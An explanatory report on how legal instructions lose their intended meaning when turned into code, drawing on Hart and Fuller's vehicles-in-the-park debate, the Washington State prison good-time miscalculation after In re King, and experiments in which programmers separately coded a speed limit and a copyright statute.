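# The gap between legal language and intended meaning when instructions go to programmers and machines

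## How an intention becomes a text and then a program

Software carries out many instructions that people first wrote for other people to read. Tax programs work out what a person owes under the tax code, benefit systems decide who gets a payment, and companies change their products because a court has told them to. A person, or lately an AI model, has to turn the text into a program, which then does what its code makes it do, whether or not the text's writers wanted that. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about how a reader applies a general rule to a particular case. Computer scientists have a closely related worry, the specification problem, which arises because people describe what a program should do in loose natural language but the program has to be exact. Merigoux (2022) argues in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* that automated legal decisions are one instance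 of this problem.

An *instruction* is any text meant to direct conduct, such as a statute, a court order, a contract term or a rule given to an AI model. Its *intended meaning* is what its author wanted done, as far as anyone can establish it. The *coder* is the person or AI model that turns the instruction into a program. A *translation error* is a difference between what the instruction requires and what the program does.

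An intention is carried out by a program in six stages: a purpose, a text, an interpretation of the text, a specification, code and a result. A highway speed limit, an example from Surden's (2011) *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*, illustrates all six. Suppose a legislature wants fewer deaths on the road (the purpose) and enacts a limit of 65 miles per hour (the text). A lawyer concludes that the limit binds every driver, though surely not an ambulance crew on a call (the interpretation). The lawyer and a programmer write that the program must take a speed reading and flag anything above 65 (the specification). The programmer writes the comparison (the code), and a driver gets a fine (the result).

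In that example, the exemption for ambulances was lost between the interpretation and the specification, and no later step will restore it. The usual technical checks won't find the loss either. Marieke Huisman, a professor of software reliability, describes how researchers in formal methods separate *what* a program computes from *how* it does so, and then prove that the code meets its specification for every permitted input. Such a proof is useful, but it covers only the step from specification to code, so the speed-limit program would pass even though it fines ambulances.

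### What goes missing on the way

Much of what an instruction conveys is not in its words. In the standard account, *Logic and Conversation*, Paul Grice (1975) argues that talk is usually cooperative, so a hearer expects a speaker to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give enough information but no more. The hearer uses these expectations to infer things the speaker never said. In an example repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, one person says they are low on gas and another answers that there is a station around the corner. The driver infers that the station is open and has gas to sell, because otherwise the answer would be pointless. A program given the same answer would have the station's location but not its opening hours, unless a programmer had thought to ask for them.

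Grice remarked that his scheme needed widening to cover talk meant to direct what others do, and some of the best illustrations involve helpers. Someone mending a car who needs four screws, for example, expects the assistant to hand over four, rather than two or six. How far this carries over to law is less clear, because the two people at the car want the same thing for the moment, while a taxpayer and a tax office may not. Merigoux points out that legal texts and contracts exist to record a compromise in terms all parties can accept, and are not written with machines in mind. So when a statute is silent on something, the drafters may have left it out because any sensible reader would supply it, or because they could not agree on it, and a coder has to guess which.

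A text is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings, even when no words are missing. For example, a benefit for anyone who is "over 60 and disabled or unemployed" could be for people who are (over 60 and disabled) or unemployed, or for people who are over 60 and (disabled or unemployed). An unemployed person of 30 qualifies only on the first reading. In Python and most other common programming languages, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so a coder who types the rule in the order of the English words chooses the first reading, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice. Exceptions can also be ambiguous. If members may bring guests and pets, except on Sundays, the exception may apply to both guests and pets or only to pets.

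Real statutes contain the same fault on a larger scale. Grimmelmann (2022), in *Programming Languages and Law*, takes an example from the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky. The US tax code defined "home equity indebtedness" by reference to "acquisition indebtedness", which had a $1 million limit, but didn't make clear whether that limit also applied within the second definition. Nobody had a reason to want this ambiguity. Merigoux considers grammatical and structural ambiguities fairly easy to fix, because the legislature only has to say which reading it meant, but thinks deliberately open terms are a much bigger problem.

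Those open terms are vague, meaning that they have clear cases and borderline cases with no sharp line between them. The best-known illustration comes from the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) considers a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. He says the rule plainly covers a car, then asks about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes. General words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases", a feature Hart later called the *open texture* of language. Finding the right brackets can resolve an ambiguous "and" or "or", but rereading the rule does not settle whether it covers roller skates, so somebody has to decide.

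Some gaps arise because nobody foresaw the case. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart imagines an electrically propelled toy car in the park. The difficulty goes beyond the vagueness of the word "vehicle". The rule-makers had decided that quiet in the park was worth excluding cars and buses, but they had not weighed quiet against children's pleasure in toy cars, because the question had not come up. Hart attributes such gaps to ignorance of future facts and to the partly unformed aim that results from it. The rule therefore has no intended meaning on this point for a coder to find.

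### No vehicles in the park

Hart's example started one of the longest-running disputes in legal theory. Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, replied in the same issue of the *Harvard Law Review*. Schauer (2008) notes in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller largely accepted the penumbra but challenged the idea that language alone fixes a core. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked about a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule excludes it.

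Fuller's explanation of the easy cases matters more for coding than his truck example. He argues that we exclude the noisy car without hesitation because every plausible purpose of the rule leads to the same answer. Whether the drafters wanted quiet or wanted to protect pedestrians, the car must go. The reader consults the purpose without noticing. Fuller adds a second rule, a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. One man waits for a delayed train at three in the morning and dozes upright on a bench. Another arrives with a blanket and pillow, and an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Only the first man slept, and Fuller asks whether a judge who fined only the second would have been unfaithful to the law.

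If Hart is right, a coder can build the core of a rule from its words and leave the doubtful cases to someone else. But Fuller's view implies that even the line of code that refuses cars assumes something about the rule's purpose, and that the coder won't notice this assumption until a case comes up like a truck mounted on a pedestal as a war memorial.

*An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) reports four studies of how people read rules. In the second, which is the most direct test, the researchers gave 200 volunteers, about half of them with legal training, four short rules: no shoes in the house, no vehicles in the park, no sleeping at the station and no cellphones in class. For each rule they wrote cases that broke the text, defeated the purpose, did both or did neither, and asked whether the person in the story had violated the rule.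 The shoe rule, whose purpose is to keep the floor clean, serves as the example here, but the percentages are estimates across all four rules.

| Example | Breaks the text | Defeats the purpose | Judged a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty boots | yes | yes | 93% |
| Brand-new shoes | yes | no | 62% |
| Muddy bare feet | no | yes | 22% |
| Clean bare feet | no | no | 4% |

Text and purpose both mattered, but text mattered more. Legal training made little difference; among lawyers and law students, the two middle figures were 58% and 25%. The vehicles rule was the only one that did not fit the pattern. The researchers had used a toy car as their example of a harmless vehicle, and most participants seem to have thought it was not a vehicle.

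The other studies suggest that the balance of 62 against 22 is not fixed. In the first, 272 people judged cases under a restaurant's ban on dogs, which the owner had made to stop customers being bothered. Nine in ten thought that a quiet dog hidden in a purse broke the rule, but only 48% thought a guide dog did, although both are dogs and neither bothers anyone much. The third study asked each participant a single question about 24 borderline cases, such as a driver who dictates a text message under a law against texting at the wheel. Judgments that someone had broken the rule correlated about as strongly with moral blame (0.61) as with the text (0.55).

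The fourth study, with 364 participants, looked for the reason. On a seven-point scale, participants who were not asked separately about blame rated harmless breaches of the text and harmful evasions of it almost the same, at 3.46 and 3.54. Those who were also asked about blame rated them 4.58 and 3.45. People read the rule more literally when they could say in a separate answer that the driver was at fault. Struchiner and colleagues leave open whether morality is part of the ordinary idea of a rule or only interferes with applying it. They also did not try to match the textual and purposive breaches for seriousness, and their participants were volunteers, recruited largely through social media, who judged toy rules. The studies did not test coders, but if a small change in the questionnaire affects readers this much, two coders given the same statute with different briefings could well derive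 different rules from it.

### Against what is a program wrong?

Judging a program wrong requires a standard to compare it with, and legal theorists disagree about what that standard is. Purposivists look to the aims of an instruction. Fuller identified these by asking what worthwhile end the rule serves, rather than what the rule-maker happened to have in mind. Intentionalists look for the meaning the rule-maker had in mind. Textualists hold that the enacted words, taken in their ordinary sense, are the law. Struchiner and colleagues cite arguments that following the text makes decisions quicker and cheaper, lets people with different moral views know what to expect of each other, and often leads judges to make fewer mistakes than they would by seeking the best outcome in every case.

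Sceptics deny that a legislature has a single intention, because its members often want different outcomes and agree only on a text. Hart made a related point in 1958 against the theory that law is the command of a sovereign, meaning a person or group whom everyone habitually obeys. He argued that a legislature whose membership keeps changing does not fit that description well.

If the park installs an automatic barrier that refuses Fuller's truck, a textualist will say that the program is right and that anyone who dislikes the result should ask the council to amend the rule. A purposivist who thinks the rule is there for safety will say that the program is wrong even though it matches the words exactly. An intentionalist will want to know what the council had in mind. A sceptic thinks there is no such fact to check, and can call the program wrong only by a public standard, such as the enacted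 words, a later court ruling or an official specification.

Some translation errors count as errors on every one of these views, such as a barrier that lets ordinary cars through. A barrier that reproduces an obvious slip of the pen is wrong on almost every view, since even fairly strict literalists have accepted the doctrine of scrivener's error, under which courts correct a plain mistake in a text. The choice of view matters when text and purpose diverge, and anyone who alleges an error in those cases needs to say which standard they are using.

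### Deciding every case beforehand

Judges face these difficulties too, but they can wait until a dispute has happened, then decide that one case with the facts in front of them and two parties arguing. Merigoux calls the contrast with software a "major and fundamental incompatibility", because a programmer has to decide how the program will behave for all possible inputs before any of them arrive. Every year, tax offices must have their programs ready by collection time, before any court has ruled on the new provisions, so officials decide hypothetical cases in private.

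The first problem is the number of cases. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a household allow 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, and the French income tax program takes thousands of input variables. Lawyers can write test cases, each a set of facts with the correct answer worked out by hand, but these will cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

When a statute does not cover a situation, the question stays open until somebody asks it, but a program generally produces an answer anyway, from whichever branch the facts fall into. Merigoux gives the example of a programmer who assumes, while coding a family benefit, that each child belongs to one household. A lawyer working alongside the programmer may ask about parents with split custody. If no lawyer is there, the program will still either pay somebody or pay nobody, and the programmer will have unknowingly made policy for these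 families.

The barrier's coder likewise has to turn the word "vehicle" into a test of some kind. Critics of a mechanical approach to language have long warned about the results of such tests. According to the course notes in Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a judge who fixes on certain features as the mark of a vehicle may find that helicopters can land in the park and wheelchairs have to stay out. Hart objected that freezing a rule's meaning in this way settles questions "in advance, but also in the dark". A judge should avoid doing this, but a coder cannot avoid it entirely. The program can ask its user to choose between readings or hand doubtful cases to an official, but both options cost money and work only for doubts that the coder foresaw.

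Turning law into code also changes who interprets it. In court, a defendant may argue for a favourable reading until a judge rules on it. Merigoux compares someone who deals with an agency's program to a defendant bound by the prosecutor's reading of the law.

### Bugs and misreadings

Programmers say a program has a bug when it does something other than what was wanted. *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs* (Grimmelmann, 2023) compares legal interpretation with the interpretation of software and distinguishes three meanings a program might have. Its *naive functional meaning* is whatever happens when it runs on a particular machine. If a cash machine pays out $1,000 to anyone who holds down the right six buttons, then on this view the money is theirs. Its *literal functional meaning* is what it would do on a correctly working computer, which excludes the effects of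 hardware faults but not of programming mistakes. Its *ordinary functional meaning* is what reasonable people in the programmer's position would expect it to do if it had no bugs. Grimmelmann gives the example of a program that is meant to draw an octagon but turns 135 degrees at each corner instead of 45. Taken literally, it is a correct program for drawing an eight-pointed star, and only someone who knows that the programmer wanted an octagon can call it buggy.

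The second meaning relates to the third roughly as text relates to intention in law, and the choice between them likewise depends on why one is asking. A US appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction for releasing a software worm because the worm used a mail program in ways unrelated to its intended function. The court thus chose ordinary meaning. But a website owner who misspells "Disallow" as "Dsallow" in the file that lists which pages search engines should skip has no grounds to complain when they index those pages, because nobody can expect every search company to plan for every typo.

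Huisman, in a published reply, objects that computer science already has a precise notion of what a program means, its formal semantics, and that what the program is *for* belongs in a separate specification, ideally a formal one. That is good engineering, but for legal software someone must still derive the specification from the statute. The comparison with bugs fails here, because a programmer who misreads a benefit rule and codes the misreading flawlessly has written exactly the program they intended. Their colleagues may find nothing to fix. The program still mistranslates the rule, so testing software against its makers' expectations can miss the mistakes that matter most to the people it governs.

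### Which law is settled enough to code

Tax software works despite these difficulties. Surden opens by noting that the US tax authority routinely accepted returns prepared by programs such as TurboTax, even though legal scholars tended to say that legal reasoning involves too much judgment for a computer. Surden explains this with the *variable determinacy thesis*, which holds that legal outcomes are more predictable in some areas of law than in others, and that computers can reach legal conclusions only where outcomes are relatively determinate.

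Determinacy in this sense is the absence of choice. At each step of a legal decision (which laws apply, what their words mean, whether to make an exception), an official may have several options or hardly any, and the more options there are, the harder the outcome is to predict. In personal income tax, the sources are a fixed set of statutes, regulations and official interpretations, and by custom officials seldom look outside it. Constitutional law leaves far more choice. In one study that Surden cites, experts predicted the outcomes of US Supreme Court cases correctly 59% of the time, and a statistical model was correct 75% of the time.

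Surden's thesis sits between two extremes: the view that every case is a hard case and the hope of automating law in general. *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, an essay by the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, points out that a single easy case refutes the first. Surden's answer to the second is that determinacy is necessary for automation but not sufficient. Surden's 2011 article concerns programs that follow explicit rules, so it does not address AI models that read a statute directly. Lawyers and programmers who coded a bankruptcy statute together also provided evidence against the thesis.

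Much of the variation comes from the difference between rules and standards. A rule fixes the outcome in advance, as "65 miles per hour" does, while a standard such as "undue hardship" or "reasonable care" leaves it to later judgment. Grimmelmann's 2022 article lists reliance on rules first among the features that make an area of law suitable for code, along with participants who value clarity and provisions that repeat the same patterns. Hart had already explained why legislatures do not use rules everywhere. A rule against killing works because hardly anything outweighs a life, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to describe. A rule for careful driving is harder to write. Stopping to look and listen is usually a small burden, but not when the driver has someone bleeding to death in the back seat, and nobody can list all such circumstances in advance.

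Lawmakers can make more of the law suitable for computers if they want to. Surden suggests that they adopt *meta-rules*, rules about how officials apply other rules, to remove choices at the points where uncertainty usually enters. The known drawback is a loss of flexibility and fairness. Hart described the same drawback fifty years earlier. A rigid definition makes a rule cover cases that its authors would have wanted to leave out if they had encountered them.

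## A court ruling coded as a wrong formula in Washington State's prisons

For about thirteen years, the Washington State Department of Corrections released some prisoners weeks before the law allowed. The department had misread a ruling of the state's Supreme Court, *In re King*, and the programmers accurately coded a formula based on that misreading. Two official investigations in 2016 reconstructed how the ruling was translated into code.

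The case involves four quantities. *Jail time* is the time a person spends in a county jail awaiting trial, which can last months. The jail can award *good time*, or days off the sentence for good behaviour. After a conviction, the judge sets a *base sentence* for the crime itself and may have to add an *enhancement*, an extra term for using a gun or other deadly weapon. The state prisons can award more good time on the base sentence but none on the enhancement, which the prisoner must serve in full.

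State law also caps the total good time a prisoner can earn in jail and prison. Prison Legal News' *Washington Good Time Cap Clarified* quotes the statute, which limited "aggregate earned early release time" to 15 percent of the sentence for serious violent offences and to one third in other cases.

### What the court decided

In 1997 a court in Snohomish County gave David King a base sentence of 190 months for assault and a 60-month enhancement for using a firearm. King had already spent 287 days in the county jail, which certified 57 days of good time. The department had prisoners serve enhancements first, because a prisoner who served one last would have no good time left to lose for misbehaving. It also counted King's enhancement from the day he entered the jail. It therefore treated the 287 days as part of the enhancement, during which prisoners cannot earn good time, and disregarded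 the 57 days.

King petitioned the courts, and the Supreme Court issued its opinion on 3 July 2002. Prison Legal News reproduces it in full below its article *Good Time Allowed on Washington Weapon Enhancements*. The decision depended on two provisions of the same statute. The first denied good time on enhancements, and the second required that any early-release programme "shall allow an offender to earn early release credits for presentence incarceration". Six of the nine justices held that the department's policy made the second provision meaningless.

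The majority then described a method that would respect both. When a prisoner arrives from jail, the department starts an enhancement "clock" at zero and lets it run to the end. The prisoner then begins the base sentence, minus the days spent in jail and the good time earned there, and can earn more good time while serving the rest. The justices wrote that the department must calculate sentences "in this manner", but a footnote let the department set the start date of the enhancement "as it chooses" if every prisoner got credit for jail days and jail good time. They gave no formula, and their description does not mention the cap.

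Three justices thought the ruling was pointless. Ireland (2002), in *In re the Personal Restraint of King*, called the majority's method "a solution to a nonexistent problem" because King would get the same credit either way.

### From the opinion to the code

Assistant Attorney General Paul Weisser made much the same prediction on the day of the ruling. He told the head of the department that the decision "probably won't result in the offenders serving more or less time", according to the Washington Governor's Office's *Investigative Report*, which two former federal prosecutors wrote in February 2016. But he expected trouble with the software, and warned that staff might have to recalculate hundreds or thousands of sentences individually.

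The prediction was correct for many prisoners. Under the old policy, they lost their jail good time but then had the whole base sentence to serve in prison, where they could earn up to a third off it. Under the court's method, they kept the jail good time but had less of the base sentence left to earn more on. If the jail had awarded good time at the full rate of one day for every two served, the two effects cancelled exactly.

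On 25 July 2002 the department's records manager sent its programmers a work request to make the prisoner-tracking system comply with *King*. The investigators attached this request as an exhibit but did not quote its instructions, so it is unclear from their account whether the records manager wrote the wrong formula or the programmers derived it. The Washington State Senate Law and Justice Committee's *Investigation of Department of Corrections Early-Release Scandal* (2016), a report by the committee's majority, blames the department for giving "incorrect instructions to programmers". The new code was probably in place by March 2003.

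The department made only part of the change the court had described. It began subtracting jail good time from the base sentence but went on counting jail days towards the enhancement, although the court had moved those days to the base sentence. The change could still look like compliance, because King had complained about losing 57 days and the new code gave them back, as the court had ordered.

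Brief summaries of the ruling tend to leave it out too. The Washington State Department of Corrections' *"Good Time" Compliance Timeline* describes *King* as requiring the department to reduce sentences by crediting good time earned in jail. The Washington State Legislature (2023) used similar words two decades after the ruling. A programmer working from either summary could easily write the wrong formula.

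The official investigators disagree about the footnote. The Washington State Senate Law and Justice Committee reads it as inviting the department to develop other methods, and says the department did so incorrectly. The governor's investigators believe that counting jail days towards the enhancement itself contradicted the ruling.

### The two formulas

The Washington Governor's Office investigators illustrate the error with a prisoner who has a base sentence of 1,490 days, has spent 138 days in jail and has earned 69 days of good time there. By the court's method, the department subtracts 138 and 69 from 1,490, which leaves 1,283 days, and the prisoner can earn a third of those as further good time. The most good time this prisoner can collect is therefore:

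69 + (1,490 − 138 − 69) / 3 = 496.67 days

The department's software subtracted only the 69 days before taking the third:

69 + (1,490 − 69) / 3 = 542.67 days

The prisoner leaves 46 days early. The software in effect allowed good time for jail days that the department was counting towards the enhancement, although the law allows no good time on an enhancement.

The investigators made an arithmetic error. They state that under the wrong formula the prisoner would have 817.34 days of the base sentence left to serve on reaching prison, but the sum they print beside it comes to 809.34. The lower number must be right, because the correct formula leaves 855.34 days and the two formulas differ by 46 days.

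Dan Pacholke, the head of the Washington State Department of Corrections, offered Northwest News Network (2016) a simpler comparison. A shopper with one coupon for $100 off and another for 20 percent off saves more by using the percentage coupon first. On a $500 purchase, the shopper then pays $300 instead of $320. The software likewise took its percentage from too large a number, which is why the department's *What is sequencing?* (2016) called the fault a "sequencing" error.

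The coupon example leaves out the cap on good time. The Washington State Department of Corrections' *Good Time Compliance Computation Q&A* (2015) lists two faults in the new code: it changed the amount of good time credited and failed to limit the total to 33 percent.

### Which total the law required

The investigators describe the correct total both as the sum above and as a flat third of the base sentence, which for 1,490 days is also 496.67 days. The two formulas are not equivalent, although the investigators treat them as if they were. The comparison that follows is this report's own calculation.

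Let B be the base sentence, J the days in jail and G the good time earned there. The court's method gives G + (B − J − G)/3. This differs from a flat third, B/3, by (2G − J)/3, which is zero only when G is half of J. The two descriptions agree in the investigators' example because G is 69 and J is 138. Real prisoners can have the same ratio. *Washington Jails Good Time Certification Based on Time in Jail*, in Prison Legal News, covers a man with 49 days of good time for 98 days served. King's ratio was much lower, at 57 days for 287.

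King at first claimed a reduction of one third but later conceded that the limit in that case was 15 percent. The table therefore gives King's figures at both rates, though the one-third rate is hypothetical. The table assumes that the prisoner earns the maximum in prison.

| | Investigators' example | King at one third (hypothetical) | King at 15 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jail days and jail good time | 138 and 69 | 287 and 57 | 287 and 57 |
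| Total by the court's method | equal to the cap | 58 days below the cap | 5 days above the cap |
| Total by the department's formula | 46 days above the cap | 38 days above the cap | 48 days above the cap |
| Release too early by | 46 days | 96 days | 48 days |

The last row compares the department's formula with the court's method or the cap, whichever allows less good time. That seems to be what the law required. The statute does not entitle a prisoner to the full amount the cap allows. It also forbids crediting good time before the prisoner has earned it, and lets the agency holding the prisoner decide how much good behaviour has earned. If a jail awarded little good time, as King's did, a flat third would let the prisoner make up the shortfall in prison. But the court's method also needs the cap, because at King's actual rate it would allow five days more than the cap.

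It is unclear whether the footnote allowed the department to keep counting jail days towards the enhancement. If it did, the prisoner would still have nearly the whole base sentence to serve in prison and could lawfully reach the flat third. In the hypothetical case, King's release would then have been 38 days early instead of 96.

The department's formula is wrong on either reading, because it puts anyone with good time from jail over the cap if they also earn the maximum in prison. Textualists and purposivists should agree on this. The cap is a number in the statute, and supporters of the 1995 law that barred good time on weapon enhancements, titled "Hard Time for Armed Crime", are very unlikely to have wanted earlier releases.

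### Why the checks failed

Kit Bail, the department's chief information officer until 2011, told the Washington State Senate Law and Justice Committee that staff tested the software by running scenarios and comparing the results with sentences the records office had worked out by hand. But the records office was applying the department's reading of *King*, so the hand calculations contained the same mistake and the answers matched. These checks could not reveal a misreading of the law, just as a proof that code meets its specification cannot reveal a mistake in the specification.

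In 2008 the department replaced the tracking system with one called OMNI. Staff reviewed the sentence calculations carefully during the move but carried the error over because they had no reason to think the old system was wrong.

In 2007 Ronda Larson, an assistant attorney general who advised the department, came close to finding the error. Larson asked in an email why prisoners were getting good time for jail days that counted towards an enhancement, but was thinking about whether the practice was legal and did not notice that it changed release dates.

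Weisser's prediction could have been an independent test of the new program. If the ruling was not supposed to change how long people served, the old and new programs should have produced the same release date for a prisoner like the one in the investigators' example. The dates would have been 46 days apart, but nobody seems to have compared them.

The error favoured the people it directly affected, so they had little reason to complain, and the investigators found no sign of a complaint in ten years. Then, in December 2012, the father of a stabbing victim learned when the attacker, Curtis Robinson, was due for release and thought the date was too early. He calculated the date by hand in minutes, without using the records office's formula. Larson recorded in a memo of 7 December that the parents had worked out that Robinson was getting more than 33 percent good time.

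The memo appears in the emails of Downey, Stigall and Larson (2012), *Should DOC reprogram OMNI to run jail time off base*. Robinson had a base sentence of only 183 days, had spent 134 days in jail and had earned 67 days of good time there. OMNI subtracted the 67 days from the base sentence and allowed another 39 days of good time on the remaining 116. The total of 106 days of good time was 58 percent of the base sentence. Larson put the lawful maximum at 60 days.

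The majority's method also did not cover Robinson's case. Jail time and jail good time came to 201 days, more than the base sentence, so subtracting both would leave a negative number. Larson had to devise a rule for this, which a programmer would also have needed. The rule in the memo reduces the good time to 60 days, uses 123 of the jail days to finish the base sentence and counts the other 11 towards the enhancement.

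The length of the base sentence makes no difference to the error, because B cancels when one formula is subtracted from the other. Larson wrongly concluded that the error arose only when the base sentence was short. Wendy Stigall, who ran the records office, discovered by trial on 26 December that the length didn't matter. She calculated another prisoner's sentence in three ways that seemed correct, and each gave a release date of 23 November 2020, whereas OMNI gave 4 September.

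But the correct date troubled Stigall, because it looked as though the department would be taking the jail good time away again, "and then we would not be following the King decision". The worry is understandable because, as Weisser had foreseen, a prisoner with good time at the full jail rate gets the same release date under the court's method as under the policy the court struck down.

### Three years to repair it

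The department first learned in December 2012 that its formula was wrong. The early releases after that resulted from management failures as well as the original mistranslation.

Larson advised the department to correct Robinson's date by hand and let everyone else wait for new software, since after a decade "a few more months is not going to make that much difference". A former records manager told the Washington Governor's Office investigators that when earlier errors came to light, staff had usually calculated the affected sentences by hand until programmers fixed the system. In January 2013 Stigall received a list of 2,786 prisoners with enhancements or mandatory terms, of whom only 103 were due for release in the next four months. Calculating a simple sentence by hand took five to ten minutes, though a complex one could take hours.

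The programmer estimated that the repair would take 20 hours to code, and the testing supervisor estimated 16 hours to test it. The department approved the work in April 2013 for release that September, then postponed it 16 times, mostly without recording a reason. Staff twice marked it as finished when it was not, apparently by mistake. During the same period, Stigall ran a statewide audit of jail good time whose six pages of instructions did not mention the error. In 2015 the programmer took several months of leave, and nobody asked the contractor for a substitute.

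The estimate was also far too low. The programmer recalled spending 80 to 100 hours on the repair around the end of 2013 without finishing it, and put in another 307 hours in late 2015. The new code then failed its initial tests. The repair may have been difficult partly because the paperwork described the symptom, too much good time, but didn't specify how the program should calculate it. The business analyst claimed to have spent three months trying to get specifications from Stigall, who denied that anyone had asked for them. The investigators doubted the analyst's account.

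The department's way of sorting requests may have slowed the repair further. Its programmers used the word "defect" for software that did not meet its requirements, and "enhancement" for a change needed because the requirements themselves were wrong. The *King* repair was an enhancement, because the code did exactly what the department had asked for. In February 2014 the manager who controlled the queue lowered the repair's severity from "serious" to "moderate", and later said that a new policy put all enhancements at that level. The investigators could not tell whether the policy had ever taken effect. If the explanation is true, the repair lost priority because the mistake was in the specification and not in the code, even though the same mistake in the code would have released prisoners just as early.

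Work resumed only in November 2015, after Stigall raised the matter with a newly appointed chief information officer. The governor heard about the error in December and told the public within a week. Staff then calculated release dates by hand until the corrected software went into use on 12 January 2016.

### How many people left early

The department initially estimated that it had released up to 3,200 people too soon, by a median of 49 days. The governor's investigators counted 1,137 early releases between December 2011 and December 2015, and as many as 2,176 between July 2002 and December 2011. The department had not yet checked the older files, and thought that up to a quarter of the people in them might not have left early, for example because they had lost good time for misbehaviour. That would reduce the older group to about 1,620 and the total from roughly 3,300 to 2,760.

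For the later period, the Washington State Department of Corrections' *Sentencing Calculation Error 2015* reports a completed review of 1,530 releases. Staff found that 399 were unaffected and the other 1,131 were affected, with an average error of 59 days. If the releases were spread evenly over the four years, about 850 of the 1,131 people affected left prison after the department learned of the mistake. The Senate committee linked two deaths to people who should still have been in prison.

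The department identified 116 people from the later group for return to custody. Most of the others no longer owed any time because they got credit for each day they had spent in the community. The Washington State Department of Corrections' *Releases of Offenders 2002-2011 with Review Status Listed* (2016) explains that case law prevented the department from sending anyone in the older group back to prison. The department left 118 of those cases uncalculated because working out the correct dates would have taken too much archival research.

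## Programmers working separately on the same rule

Washington had only one version of its formula, so nobody could see how a different programmer would have interpreted *King*. In each of two experiments, researchers had several people code the same law separately and then compared the results. One experiment used a speed limit, which is about as clear as legal rules get, and the other used part of a copyright statute.

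### One commute, 52 programs

Lisa Shay and Gregory Conti, who taught computer science at the US military academy at West Point, ran the speed-limit experiment with John Nelson, who taught English and philosophy there, and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog. They described it in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They took speed readings for an hour-long commute from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius and built a matching set of speed limits by hand. Then they asked 52 programmers to write software that would find the violations and issue mock tickets. The programmers, third-year computer science students with no legal training, worked alone and had two weeks.

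According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the researchers told one group of students to implement "the letter of the law" and another to follow the law's intent. They gave a third group a written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy, and explained it to the students.

The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) puts the upper end at over 500 tickets for the one-hour trip. The police stationed at most two cars on that route on any day, and often none.

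Some of this spread probably came from the instructions, because a student told to follow the letter of the law has less room for leniency than one told to follow its intent. The full range therefore overstates how much coders differ when given the same instructions. But even the literal wording of a speed limit does not specify how many offences a driver commits by speeding for a minute.

### Ten readings from the same drive

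Two programs can issue different numbers of tickets from the same speed readings. Suppose the limit is 65 miles per hour and a sensor takes ten readings at equal intervals: 64, 66, 68, 64, 67, 72, 76, 71, 65 and 66. A program that treats each reading above the limit as an offence issues seven tickets, while one that treats each unbroken run of speeding as a single offence issues three, the first for 66 and 68, the second for 67, 72, 76 and 71, and the third for the final 66.

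The coder also has to choose a sampling rate and a tolerance, which is how far above the limit a reading must be before it counts. The table gives the number of tickets for each combination. The number before the slash is the total if each reading that counts is a separate offence, and the number after it is the total if each unbroken run of those readings is one offence.

| Tolerance | All ten readings | 1st, 3rd, 5th, 7th and 9th only | 2nd, 4th, 6th, 8th and 10th only |
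|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 4 / 2 |
| 5 mph | 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| 10 mph | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

The same stretch of driving therefore results in anywhere from zero to seven tickets. Sampling less often can also merge separate offences. The odd-numbered readings miss the moment when the driver slowed to 64, so 68, 67 and 76 look like one continuous violation.

A statute that forbids driving above 65 miles per hour makes 66 illegal, but it doesn't specify whether the police must ticket someone for 66, when one offence ends and the next begins, or how often anyone should check. Nobody needed these answers when an officer with a speed gun took one reading and wrote at most one ticket. Officers also allowed drivers some leeway, usually 5 to 10 miles per hour, according to Ars Technica. Practical Ethics points out that some leeway is practical because the experimenters'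 car exceeded the limit on hills even with cruise control set exactly at the limit.

Textualists and purposivists could argue about the tolerance, but it is hard to see how either could defend a ticket for each sensor reading. Five hundred tickets in an hour is about one every seven seconds, and a sensor that sampled twice as often would produce roughly a thousand for the same driving. Neither the words of a speed limit nor any plausible purpose makes the number of offences depend on how often the sensor takes a reading.

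Existing speed cameras mostly avoid the problem because each stands at a fixed point and checks each car once as it passes. *Data Enforced* (2021) found that cameras at 29 sites in Washington, D.C., ticketed an average of 1.18% of passing traffic in their first month and 0.79% after a year. *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) describes other systems that calculate speeds between cameras set miles apart. Such a system would record only the average of the ten readings, 67.9, and would issue one ticket with no tolerance or none with a tolerance of 5. The smartphone method, which infers speeds and reports vehicles automatically, could make enforcement much cheaper than fixed cameras do, but its programmers will have to decide what counts as one offence.

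Shay and colleagues concluded that programs would keep varying widely unless a legislature or police body took precautions such as writing a specification and testing the software rigorously. A specification should help because it answers open questions before anyone starts coding, but the researchers wrote those answers themselves. If students who followed the specification produced similar programs, that would show they could carry out the researchers' choices, and a legislature might have chosen differently. The researchers cautioned against leaving such choices to outside contractors. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), they argued that someone with real rule-making authority needs to decide even details that look minor.

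### Three coders and a copyright statute

The West Point students did not know the law, which might explain some of their differences. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) used three legally trained research assistants as coders. The three had already spent time encoding Australian statutes together, though their programming experience varied. The experiment lasted two weeks in late 2020 and used the Australian Copyright Act.

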